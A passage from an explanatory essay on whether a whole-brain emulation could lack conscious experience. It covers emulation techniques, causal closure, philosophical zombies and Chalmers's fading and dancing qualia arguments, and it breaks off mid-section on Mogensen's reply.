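# Could an emulated brain leave out something that experience does?

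## What does an emulated brain copy, and at what level of detail?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to do what that brain would have done. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Neuroscientists have basic models of the brains of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, and in May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated that a human emulation was a few decades away. The prospect also interests philosophers of mind, because such a model might match a brain's behaviour and still leave out something that experience, or living tissue, contributed to that behaviour.

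To say whether an emulated brain is missing anything, we need to know what was copied. Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a woman who has died and builds a model from the scan. The model talks to her sister, tells the woman's jokes, describes the dog they had as children, and passes every test that the laboratory's psychologists have prepared. If the sister asks whether anything is missing, an engineer might list molecules that the model does not represent, while a philosopher might wonder whether it feels anything when it laughs.

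### From tissue to a running model

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It receives input from other neurons, and when the voltage across its outer membrane rises past a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels along a fibre to the next cells. Neurons meet at synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and the strength of that effect changes with use. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a single neuron can have thousands of synapses. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which.

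*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers would build a model from a brain. They would first use electrodes or microscopes to record when neurons fire, because recording needs a living animal and scanning at the resolution of single synapses destroys the tissue. To scan the brain, technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. For a human brain, the images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

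The result is a wiring map, which does not yet do anything. Electron microscopy shows little of the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. The modeller therefore gives each neuron an equation with adjustable numbers, its parameters. In one of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the voltage u obeys

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the membrane, u_rest is the resting voltage, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back towards rest. When u reaches the threshold, the model neuron fires and u drops to a reset value. More detailed equations model the ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross the membrane, and can treat several sections of a neuron's branches separately.

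Fitting means adjusting the parameters until the model's neurons fire as the recorded ones did. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different sets of parameters can give similar outputs, so we can't tell from a good match which set is the biological one. Fitting a human brain is harder, since they expect that single-cell recordings across a whole human brain will probably never be possible. The woman's laboratory would have to infer most of its parameters from structure. Structure offers some guidance (in mouse cortex the size of a synapse predicts its strength quite well), but inferring parameters from it leaves a lot of room for error.

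Once the parameters are in place, the laboratory can run the model. It feeds in encoded sights and sounds, updates the state of every neuron in small time steps, and converts the output into speech or movement in a robot or virtual body. The closest attempt at human scale was at Fudan University in China, where researchers ran 86 billion model neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors at about 1/120 of natural speed. As Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer*, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, perhaps a fifth or a tenth of the real number. The model was a test of feasibility and did not reproduce a recognisable person.

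### Simulation and emulation

People often use the words "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, separated them. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Their strict version goes like this. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t. The state changes by a rule f and yields an output through a function g:

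x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where I is now the input to the whole system. A model has its own state X, its own rule F and its own output function G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same input, it gives the same output within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, once one has paired each state of the model with a state of the brain. In a mere simulation the resemblance may come entirely from G. Almost anything can go on inside, so long as the last step turns it into the right words. Since brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard for practical use, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

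Zanichelli and colleagues restate the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. Such a model can pick up the diarist's style and opinions and write convincing new entries. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different inner states could have led to the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the trace the event left in the brain, or report having none.

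There is some evidence of a similar failure in practice, though it comes from surveys rather than diaries. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compares people's answers with those of their language-model "twins". In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice sways the chooser, the twins closely reproduced the average human effect but gave almost no information about which individuals departed from the average.

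Under the restated definition, an emulation reproduces the causes of behaviour "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The level of detail is the smallest kind of part that the model represents. If the laboratory chose whole neurons, its model may emulate the woman's brain as a network in which each spike follows from the same earlier spikes as in her brain. But the model only simulates the inside of each neuron, using a formula that produces the right spike without representing how the living cell builds proteins and burns sugar. If the formula omits something that matters, there is a fidelity gap between the model and the brain, even if the wiring is exact.

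### How fine must the copy be?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain. The coarsest treats the brain as a set of abstract computing modules. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and voltages in the parts of each neuron, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism. Level 7 adds proteins, and the remaining levels go down through single molecules to quantum interactions at level 11. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants in an informal poll expected that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two thought that an emulation might have to go down to level 8 or 9, at least initially, and two were more hopeful about coarse models. These were informed guesses by a small group, and nobody has since measured which level is enough.

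An emulation that leaves out atomic detail relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details at smaller scales. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict how a laser's light grows without following every atom, but turbulent fluids don't. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, then according to Sandberg and Bostrom whole brain emulation would be infeasible, and coarser models would be simulations rather than emulations.

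Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales. This makes sense because a model can have exact wiring but crude chemistry. The scales include plasticity, the changes in connections that activity causes and learning depends on, and neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole populations of neurons respond.

| Scale | Pure simulation | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
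|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Artificial connections | Simple statistical rules | Complex statistical rules, partly from real wiring data | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons | Subclasses of neuron | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term changes | Longer-term changes, such as those that depend on spike timing | Growth and pruning of connections |
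| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator | Several interacting modulators | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Temporal resolution | No time, or only "before" and "after" | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower | Timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |

Further scales cover the share of neurons in the model and the detail within each one. The bar for a "minimal brain emulation", the least that would count as an emulation at all, is as high as the right-hand column for connectivity. On most of the other scales it is lower, or there is none. In the web edition of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require that the model:

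- cover approximately all the brain's neurons (their threshold for a "whole brain" is 90% of neurons in one version of the report, and 95% of neurons across 95% of the volume in the other)
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
- represent the diversity of cell types
- use at least point neurons, which treat each neuron as a single unit without branches
- run at the timescale of spikes.

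This list does not include plasticity or neuromodulation, so a model could qualify even if its synapses stayed as they were at the scan. The woman's emulation might talk all afternoon about the family dog and keep no lasting memory of the visit. Zanichelli and colleagues state that the list sets a threshold for candidates and that accuracy should be judged separately, against biological data.

In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) calls an emulation "biologically faithful" only if it includes the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, non-neural cells, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. But he considers it "absolutely unclear" how accurate an emulation must be to preserve a person's identity.

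Zanichelli and colleagues call it "a strictly empirical question" which of these details are necessary. Researchers can build one model with a feature and one without it, compare both with recordings from the animal, and keep the feature if it improves the match. Neuroscientists have not yet done enough of this work to agree. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, but respondents did not agree on how detailed a scan would have to be to read a memory out. Their median estimate of the probability that the structure of a well-preserved brain could in theory yield a successful emulation was around 40%. Fewer than one in eight of the people invited replied, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion in the field.

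The empirical method can find only details that affect neural activity or behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report, which is reasonable in a technical survey, but their criteria therefore do not address what experience requires. If some feature of the brain mattered to experience without affecting neural activity or behaviour, modellers would have no reason to keep it, and no recording would show that it was missing.

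### Experience and what carries it

Experience here means what it is like for someone to see, feel or think, such as the ache of a bad tooth or the look of a red door. Philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness. Being able to talk about a toothache is different from feeling one, and part of the dispute is whether the talk could occur without the feeling.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by what carries out that role. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state injury tends to cause and that makes a creature pull away, complain and avoid the same thing next time. On this view, a silicon circuit is in pain if it has a state that plays the same role in all the respects that count.

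According to substrate dependence, experience requires a particular kind of physical material or physical organisation. Running the right program does not supply it, just as a program that models digestion does not break down food. The view need not favour living cells. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and possibly reviving people, describes a disagreement of this kind. Some researchers think it would be enough to capture what each relevant component of the brain computes from its inputs. Others hold that the parts of the emulation must physically act on one another as the parts of the brain do, which might require neuromorphic hardware, meaning circuits modelled on neurons.

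A functionalist does not have to accept that the woman's emulation is conscious. A functional duplicate is a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the original's parts at a stated level of detail, and a functionalist may think the laboratory picked too coarse a level. If the roles that make up pain include events inside single neurons, a model whose smallest parts are whole neurons leaves out some of those roles. So the engineer's list of missing molecules can be relevant even for a philosopher who doesn't care what the parts are made of.

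### Three questions in one

When the sister asks whether anything is missing, she could mean any of three things.

She may want to know whether the emulation behaves as the woman would have. In the extreme case, Sandberg and Bostrom's test is that people who knew the woman could not tell her answers from the machine's. Observing the emulation can settle much of this, though one day of observation would show only a small part of how it behaves over a lifetime.

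She may be asking whether the emulation has any experience, such as enjoying the joke. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a separate criterion, called "mind emulation". It depends on the assumption that different physical systems can have the same mental state. They think it is not obvious that an emulation that reproduced the brain's behaviour would also meet this criterion, and they do not examine the question.

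Or the sister may be asking whether the woman's experience helped cause what she did. When the woman touched a hot pan and swore, the pain she felt may have helped make her swear. Or the signals in her nerves may have caused both the pain and the swearing, with the pain itself having no effect. That second possibility is what epiphenomenalism claims: physical events cause experience, but experience causes nothing physical. None of Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria addresses this question, because it is about the original brain and would arise even if no one had ever thought of copying it.

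A functionalist will usually answer yes each time, provided the emulation was detailed enough. An epiphenomenalist denies that the woman's pain made her swear, but may either accept or deny that the machine feels anything. On that view, the machine could swear at a hot pan just as she did, whether or not it felt the heat.

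## If experience affects behaviour, must an emulation without it behave differently?

Suppose the woman's pain did help to make her swear at the hot pan, and suppose her emulation feels nothing. The emulation then lacks something that caused her behaviour, so we might expect it to behave differently sooner or later. The argument goes like this:

1. Experience causes some of the woman's behaviour.
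2. The emulation has no experience.
3. So some of the emulation's behaviour will differ from hers.

Even if experience affects behaviour, an emulation without it need not behave differently, because something else in the emulation could have the same effects. Similarly, if the man who opens the village shop each morning falls ill, the shop may still open on time because his daughter has a key. To conclude that the emulation would behave differently, we have to add the premise that nothing else in it has the effects that experience had in the woman whose brain was emulated. The conclusion then follows, at least for situations in which the absence of those effects would have changed what she did.

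### Relevant or irreplaceable?

A cause is relevant if it contributes to an effect in a given system, and irreplaceable if nothing else could make the same contribution. Pain could be relevant to the woman's swearing without being irreplaceable. Anyone who thinks that every emulation without experience must behave differently is assuming the stronger claim, that experience is irreplaceable.

A commenter illustrated the difference with kidneys in a debate under the LessWrong forum post *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* (2013). A kidney cleans blood with roughly a million small filtering units called nephrons. A dialysis machine cleans blood without nephrons, but that doesn't mean nephrons do nothing in kidneys. In the same way, the commenter argued, experience could cause a person's talk about experience even if a silicon emulation produced the same talk without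 having experience.

Another commenter objected that engineers design dialysis machines to do the kidney's job. A team copying a kidney part by part might instead forget one type of cell. If that cell does something, the copy should fail, so a copy that works perfectly gives the team reason to doubt that the cell ever did anything. On this view, an emulation is more like the copied kidney than the dialysis machine, because its builders copy neurons and synapses and aren't trying to build a replacement for experience.

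The laboratory's engineers copy the brain's wiring, but they also fit the emulation's parameters to recordings. Suppose that feeling pain makes certain neurons fire more readily. Those neurons will fire more in recordings from people in pain, and the fitting procedure will set the parameters to reproduce the extra firing. The emulation will then reproduce this effect of pain without feeling pain. The match results from the fitting, not from coincidence, and the engineers need not know what they have replaced.

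Fitting can only do this for effects that show up in the recordings, though, and the laboratory would have few recordings from human brains. Dialysis has a similar limit. A dialysis machine filters the blood, but it doesn't release the hormone that healthy kidneys produce to stimulate the production of red blood cells, so patients often become anaemic unless doctors treat them for it.

The analogy also breaks down because a machine that cleans blood is really cleaning it, whatever its parts, while a machine that says "ouch" at the right moments may or may not be in pain. So the kidney example shows that behaviour could survive the loss of experience, but not whether an emulation has lost it.

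### Causal closure and exclusion

Physics provides a more general reason to think that something other than experience could produce the same behaviour. Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When the woman swore, the air vibrated because her vocal cords moved, her vocal cords moved because nerves fired, the nerves fired because of earlier activity in her brain, and so on back to the heat on her skin. If closure holds, we can trace this whole chain without appealing to anything outside physics.

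The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) treats closure as a claim about the world that evidence could in principle overturn. Supporters of closure argue that physicists have explained a great many events without ever needing a separate mental cause. Some also appeal to the conservation of energy, since a non-physical mind would seem to have to add energy to the brain. That argument is weaker than it looks. C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a mind might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the total, and in 1981 Averill and Keating found no version of the law that physicists had confirmed and that ruled out such a mind. Other critics attack closure directly, including the physicist Henry Stapp, who thinks physics has causal gaps that the mind fills.

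The wording of the principle matters. *Explaining Causal Closure* gives a modest version, following the philosopher Jaegwon Kim: if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time. This allows the event to have a non-physical cause as well. *Varieties of Causal Closure* quotes a much stronger version, also from Kim, on which no causal chain crosses between the physical and the non-physical. If experience is non-physical, the stronger version rules out even epiphenomenalism, because epiphenomenalists think brain events cause experience.

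Since the modest version permits a second cause, it does not by itself leave experience with nothing to do. Kim's exclusion argument adds a ban on routine double causation. Applied to the woman, it runs:

1. Her pain is not the same thing as the physical state of her brain that underlies it.
2. That physical state is sufficient to make her swear.
3. Her behaviour does not routinely have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.
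4. So her pain does not cause her to swear.

Kim thought it absurd to suppose that every action has two complete causes that always happen to agree. If we are more confident that pain makes people swear than that pain differs from a brain state, we can reverse the argument and conclude that pain is a brain state. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* describes a family of arguments of this kind. Their premises are closure, the ban on double causation and the claim that some mental events have physical effects, and their conclusion is that at least some mental events are physical events.

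The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies that keep pain distinct from the brain state but still give it an effect. In the first, pain inherits its causal powers from the brain state. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, and we don't treat them as competing causes, because the foot is part of Gus. Pain's causal powers may likewise be part of the brain state's. In the second reply, the two causes explain different things. If a belief makes someone hail a cab, the exact brain state explains the particular arm movement, and the belief explains why that movement counted as hailing a cab. But the brain state produces the arm movement, and in that setting making the movement already is hailing a cab, so the belief seems to have nothing left to explain.

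Some philosophers think the exclusion argument proves too much. It applies to any property that different physical arrangements can share, including most of those that biologists and geologists study. If we still accept that earthquakes knock down buildings, perhaps we can also accept that pain causes behaviour. Kim's defenders reply that we still need to explain how such properties can cause anything. *Explaining Causal Closure*, written by a physicalist, argues that reductive physicalists must give up causal arguments against dualism and object to it on other grounds.

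For the emulation, closure matters more than exclusion. If physical causes are sufficient for everything the woman does, then a model that gets all of those causes right will do what she would have done, whether or not it feels anything, because its counterparts of those causes will produce its behaviour. But we can't work out from closure how much physical detail the laboratory has to include.

### What each view predicts

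In the comments on *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), an essay against epiphenomenalism by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a reader named Stephen posed a dilemma. Either consciousness has no effect on behaviour, or a completely detailed simulation of a person, using only the physics we know, would fail to behave like that person. Another reader, Nick, replied that the simulation would behave like the person and would be conscious, because "consciousness" refers to some complex physical property. Stephen compared this to temperature. A physicist can simulate every molecule of a gas without adding temperature as an extra ingredient, and the simulated gas will still behave as a hot gas does. He counted this as a form of epiphenomenalism. That seems wrong, since heating the gas in a balloon can burst it, and a model can include a cause without having a separate term for it in the equations.

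The philosopher David Chalmers sorts the views into six types, described in a review of his book *The Character of Consciousness*. Types A to C are materialist. Type D is interactionist dualism, on which experience is non-physical and affects the brain. Type E is epiphenomenalism, and type F is a monism usually named after Bertrand Russell. The table below has two materialist views instead of Chalmers's three. In the table, a physical emulation counts as complete if the model represents every physical process that affects the brain's behaviour and gets the effects right, apart from chance. No laboratory is close to building one, but the idea helps to distinguish the views.

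| View | Does a complete physical emulation diverge? | Does an incomplete one diverge? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience is a physical process | No. The model's counterpart of the process has the same effects, whether or not the emulation feels anything. | Yes, if it omits that process or another that affects behaviour, and nothing compensates. |
| Experience is a functional role | No. The emulation fills the role, so it has the experience too. | Yes, if the omission disrupts a role that affects behaviour. |
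| Epiphenomenalism | No. Experience never affected behaviour. | Yes, if an omitted process affects behaviour, but never because experience is missing. |
| Interactionist dualism | Yes, unless something reproduces the non-physical effect. | Yes, for the same reason, and because of any physical omission that matters. |
| Russellian monism | No. The emulation reproduces the structure that physicists describe. | Yes, if it omits part of that structure and the part affects behaviour. |

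If experience is a physical process, it may be, for example, a particular kind of electrochemical activity. The emulation's computer stores numbers that represent this activity, and those numbers make the model swear. This doesn't settle whether the computer also feels pain. Integrated information theory, which ties experience to the physical causal structure of a system, allows for an emulation that behaves correctly and feels nothing. In that case, the woman's pain helped cause her swearing, and the laboratory replaced it with numbers that have the same effect. An incomplete model is riskier because the laboratory may unknowingly leave out the process that constitutes pain.

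A functionalist would reject the argument's second premise. On this view, it is contradictory to say that an emulation lacks pain if everything that pain does still happens in it. An emulation that only behaves correctly for a short time could still lack experience, because many of pain's effects are on other mental states and may not show in its behaviour.

Epiphenomenalists reject the first premise instead. Few philosophers are comfortable doing so, although Frank Jackson accepted the view in 1982, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. For an epiphenomenalist, any fault in the emulation's behaviour has a physical explanation, even when the emulation also lacks experience.

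Interactionist dualism is the view most favourable to the argument that an emulation without experience must behave differently. On this view, experience makes neurons fire when physical causes alone would not have, so physical causal closure is false and a model of the physical causes leaves something out. However, the philosopher Eugene Mills defends a form of dualism on which an action's mental and physical causes are each sufficient. Without the mental cause, the action would still happen, so the emulation would not behave differently. Fitting the model to recordings of the brain may also hide the loss. If the same brain state always brings the same influence from experience, the recordings will include the effects of that influence, and the fitted model will reproduce them. A dualist who expects the emulation to go wrong therefore has to think that the influence is irregular or that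 it occurs in situations the recordings missed. The emulation might conceivably have an experience of its own that affects its hardware, but computer chips leave little room for that, and Kleiner and Ludwig have built a theorem on this point.

Physicists describe mass and charge by their effects: mass resists acceleration, and charges attract or repel. They do not describe what the things that have mass and charge are like in themselves. According to Russellian monism, this intrinsic nature is experience, or something from which experience arises. On this view, when one brain state causes another, experience is part of the cause, and the physicist's equations describe only its effects. A computer could follow the same equations but have a different intrinsic nature.

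A commenter named Mitchell drew this conclusion in the discussion of *Zombies! Zombies?*. He argued that on a monism of this kind, nobody can remove a brain's mental properties without changing its causal workings. But one can imagine a system with the same causal pattern, and all the same problem-solving abilities, whose states are nothing like experience. He thought the two would start to differ if the system investigated what it was made of, because it would find different materials. That exception applies to any emulation on silicon. If the woman's emulation examined its own hardware, it would find circuits where she would have found cells, and it would say different things about them.

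The last column of the table is nearly the same in every row because an incomplete emulation may go wrong whichever view is true. If one does go wrong, we can't infer from that alone which view is correct.

### Reports of experience

The emulation says "I am in pain" when its virtual hand touches a virtual pan. If the model is detailed enough, this sentence comes from the same sequence of events as the woman's own report, with model neurons in place of living ones. If the emulation feels nothing, its sentence is false, and the sequence that produced her report can run from start to finish without any pain. We would then need to explain what made her report true.

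Her report was true because she was in pain. A report can be true even if the fact it describes did not cause it, just as a stopped clock sometimes shows the right time. It is harder to explain how she could know that she was in pain, because a stopped clock is unreliable even when it is right.

Chalmers faced an extreme form of this problem in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which Yudkowsky quotes at length. A philosophical zombie is a particle-for-particle duplicate of a person, under the same physical laws, that has no experience. Chalmers's zombie twin writes chapter after chapter about consciousness and says it loves deep greens and purples. Most of what it claims about its experience is false. Yet its claims must have a physical explanation in which consciousness plays no part, and since the same physical processes occur in Chalmers, that explanation covers his claims too. Chalmers found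 this "at once delightful and disturbing", but not obviously fatal to his view.

Chalmers's solution was to deny that beliefs about experience need a causal link to experience. On his view, having a red experience is itself what justifies his belief that he is having one. The twin has no such experience, so its belief lacks this justification, even though the two brains are identical. One might object that an experience with no effect on the brain can't justify anything the brain believes. Chalmers answered that if a person is more than a brain, the person may be justified even if the brain is not.

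Yudkowsky thought epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects, was deeply implausible. People focus on their own awareness, think "I am aware", and then say so aloud, so awareness certainly seems to affect their lips. He compared the epiphenomenalist to someone who receives a mysterious black box from aliens, finds that it won't boil water or turn lead into gold, and concludes that it does nothing. But the person can see the box, so it does have an effect. If it had none, it could be sitting in the living room without anyone knowing.

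Yudkowsky objected mainly to what epiphenomenalists have to assume. They believe in a non-physical experience that does nothing, so they also need a separate physical explanation of why philosophers talk about experience, and natural laws that happen to make this talk correct. He argued that, on this view, the physical part of Chalmers writes books about an inner experience that has never affected it, and the books are correct only by luck. He considered both interactionist dualism and ordinary physicalism simpler, because on either view experience causes people to talk about it.

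Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to epiphenomenalism, replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had shown the view to be strange but had not found a contradiction in it. He argued that if a law of nature guarantees the match between experience and talk, the match is no more a matter of luck than the constants of physics are. Chappell also denied that zombies hold false beliefs, because he thinks that beliefs depend partly on experience. On his view, a zombie's sentences are noises that we read meaning into, as we would if monkeys at typewriters happened to produce Chalmers's book. Another commenter, Cyan, pointed out that someone would have to search through a huge amount of gibberish to find the monkeys' copy, whereas the zombie simply writes the book.

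Chappell is right that the scenario Yudkowsky describes contains no contradiction. Yudkowsky instead has a fairly strong argument from simplicity. Chappell's claim about noises is less convincing for an emulation. If the emulation tells the sister where their father buried the dog, and she digs there and finds the collar, its words were about something, whether or not it felt anything.

*p zombies are still undead* discusses an argument that tries to derive the contradiction from a theory of how words refer. On this theory, a person can refer only to things that stand in the right causal relation to their words. If experience causes nothing, nobody could talk about it, so a world in which people discuss experiences that cause nothing would be impossible. The argument depends on this causal theory of reference, and Chappell had already rejected the corresponding theory of knowledge.

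Chalmers also replied to Yudkowsky, saying that he believed zombies were logically possible but was not committed to epiphenomenalism. He argued that if zombies are possible, then interactionist dualism, epiphenomenalism or Russellian monism is true, so a good argument against epiphenomenalism would still leave the other two. Yudkowsky responded that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true. If experience helps to make a neuron fire, a world without experience lacks one of the causes of the firing, and zombies in that world would write their papers for no reason. This is a good reply in the case of interactionist dualism. Yudkowsky was less sure about Russellian monism and admitted that he was still confused about some of the issues it raises.

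None of this settles what to think about an emulation, which is not a zombie in the strict sense. It is physically very different from a brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on zombies points out, plenty of physicalists accept that a mere functional duplicate might lack experience. They need only deny that a full physical duplicate could. (Chalmers happens to think that a functional duplicate would be conscious, on the strength of a thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time.)

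Yudkowsky made a separate argument about emulations in the discussion of *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*. He said he would stop worrying if there were evidence both that the model's synapses behave like biological ones as far as anyone can detect and that the emulated person notices no difference. A program built only to imitate a person's speech might talk about consciousness for reasons unlike ours. But he thought it would be an extraordinary accident if engineers copied synapses faithfully, destroyed the original cause of such talk, and unknowingly introduced another that produced the same talk. If they had overlooked something essential to consciousness, he would expect the emulated person to notice, stop talking about consciousness, or have endless seizures.

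Another participant mentioned brain damage that leaves patients unable to recognise their own deficits, even when doctors prove them, and suggested that whatever removed consciousness might also remove the ability to notice the loss. Yudkowsky granted that this was possible but still expected the emulation to become much worse at writing philosophy papers about consciousness. The other participant suspected that a tenured professor could lose consciousness altogether and keep publishing papers in journals.

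The commenter with the dialysis machine had a more serious objection. The immediate cause of a spoken report is a pattern of firing neurons, and a faithful synapse-level copy is designed to reproduce that pattern, so it would be no coincidence that its reports matched the original's. If experience depends on something below the level of synapses, such as what the cells are made of, replacing the cells could change or remove it while every report stayed the same. The emulation would still call tomatoes red even if they looked different to it, or if it experienced nothing at all.

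This objection works if experience is a physical process that the laboratory has replaced with something else. In that case, the woman's pain caused her report, as it seemed to, while the emulation's report had a different cause with the same effect. She knew she was in pain, and the emulation is mistaken. But the emulation would give the same account of itself just as confidently. Anyone who thinks it is wrong about its own pain has to explain what entitled the woman to be sure of hers, without pointing to anything she said or did.

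## What does replacing neurons one by one show?

The laboratory scanned the woman's brain after her death, so nobody could ask her what becoming a model was like. Philosophers have imagined a slower procedure that would let them ask, in which surgeons replace a living person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips while the patient keeps talking.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used this procedure to argue that experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, which he calls its functional organisation, and not on their material. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) A functional duplicate has the same functional organisation and is in a matching state, so a sleeping twin of someone awake would not count. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance holds that a functional duplicate of a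 conscious being has exactly the same kind of experience, provided the organisation is described in enough detail to determine all the system's behavioural dispositions. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain is probably detailed enough.

Chalmers grants that an unconscious duplicate is logically possible but claims that the laws of our world don't allow one. He supports this claim with two thought experiments, which he offers to show how much a doubter would have to accept, rather than as proof.

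### Fading qualia

Suppose the principle is false, and that a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, called Robot, feels nothing. Then imagine a series of patients between Chalmers and Robot. In the first patient, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny devices convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices convert the result back. In the next patient, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and can exchange signals digitally. The series continues until no neurons remain. If glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also matter, surgeons replace those too.

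The argument relies on Chalmers's stipulation that each chip does exactly what its neuron did for the rest of the brain. Every patient in the series is therefore a functional duplicate of Chalmers and behaves as he would.

Chalmers has vivid experience and Robot has none, so experience must disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch a whole field of experience on or off, and Chalmers points out that no known law of nature contains a jump like that.

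The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is about halfway through the replacement and is watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a slight twinge. He can't report this, because he is a functional duplicate of Chalmers and says whatever Chalmers would say. He can't notice it either, if noticing is a brain process. Joe would therefore be awake, rational and attentive, but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, and concludes that Robot is probably conscious.

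Some real people are badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as Chalmers does. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the philosopher Ned Block disagrees. Block thinks the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely, which looks like a malfunction. Chalmers might reply that Joe must be healthy because he is a functional duplicate, but this assumes that health depends only on functional organisation, which an opponent has no reason to grant. Mogensen takes the objection seriously but wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument, since something about Joe is plainly odd.

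### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Chalmers sees red. Chalmers's second thought experiment is meant to exclude this too.

If replacing the whole brain turns an experience of red into one of blue, then replacing it a tenth at a time must change the colour noticeably at some step. So there are two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their brains and see the apple on the desk differently. The surgeons build the silicon version of that tenth and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that gives control to either the living circuit or the silicon one. Chalmers again stipulates that the backup does exactly what the living circuit does and is in the matching state whenever the switch flips.

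As someone flips the switch back and forth, Chalmers's experience of the apple alternates between red and blue. He doesn't react or think that anything has changed, because the rest of his brain receives the same signals either way. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that an attentive person could miss this. He adds that the molecules in our own neurons change constantly without affecting what the neurons do. If a change of material could alter experience unnoticed, the colours we experience might be changing now without our noticing.

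He suggests that someone could in principle perform the experiment, but sees no point, because the subject is bound to report a constant red. The subject would report this, but would also do so if the colours had switched back and forth, so the report would be poor evidence that the experience stayed the same. The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that a rational person would notice the change.

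Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doubts that claim. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the replaced circuit sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain. A commenter on his post sided with Chalmers and pointed out that Chalmers only calls this implausible, not contradictory.

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, make a different complaint. They think Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They name the man with the living circuit CarboBob and the man with the silicon one SiliBob. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so experience changes when the switch flips. For anyone to experience the change, though, SiliBob would have to compare his blue with CarboBob's red. van Heuveln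 and colleagues argue that remembering a colour reuses some of the machinery for seeing it, and that machinery is now silicon. SiliBob therefore remembers the apple as blue, and for him it never changed.

This is a good explanation of why nobody notices, at least if the replaced tenth includes the part that recalls colours. Some strangeness remains, because SiliBob is now wrong about how the apple looked a second ago. Whether that is an error about his own experience depends on whether he and CarboBob are the same person. Chalmers admits that replacing half the brain might create a new person who would have no reason to notice anything, so he keeps the fraction small. According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since come to think fading qualia is the stronger of his two arguments.

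### Neither fading nor vanishing

Mogensen's own reply to the fading argument allows for perfect chips. He imagines someone who thinks experience is a pattern of activity in brain tissue, much as water is H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As the surgeons replace more neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing carrying it counts as a brain.

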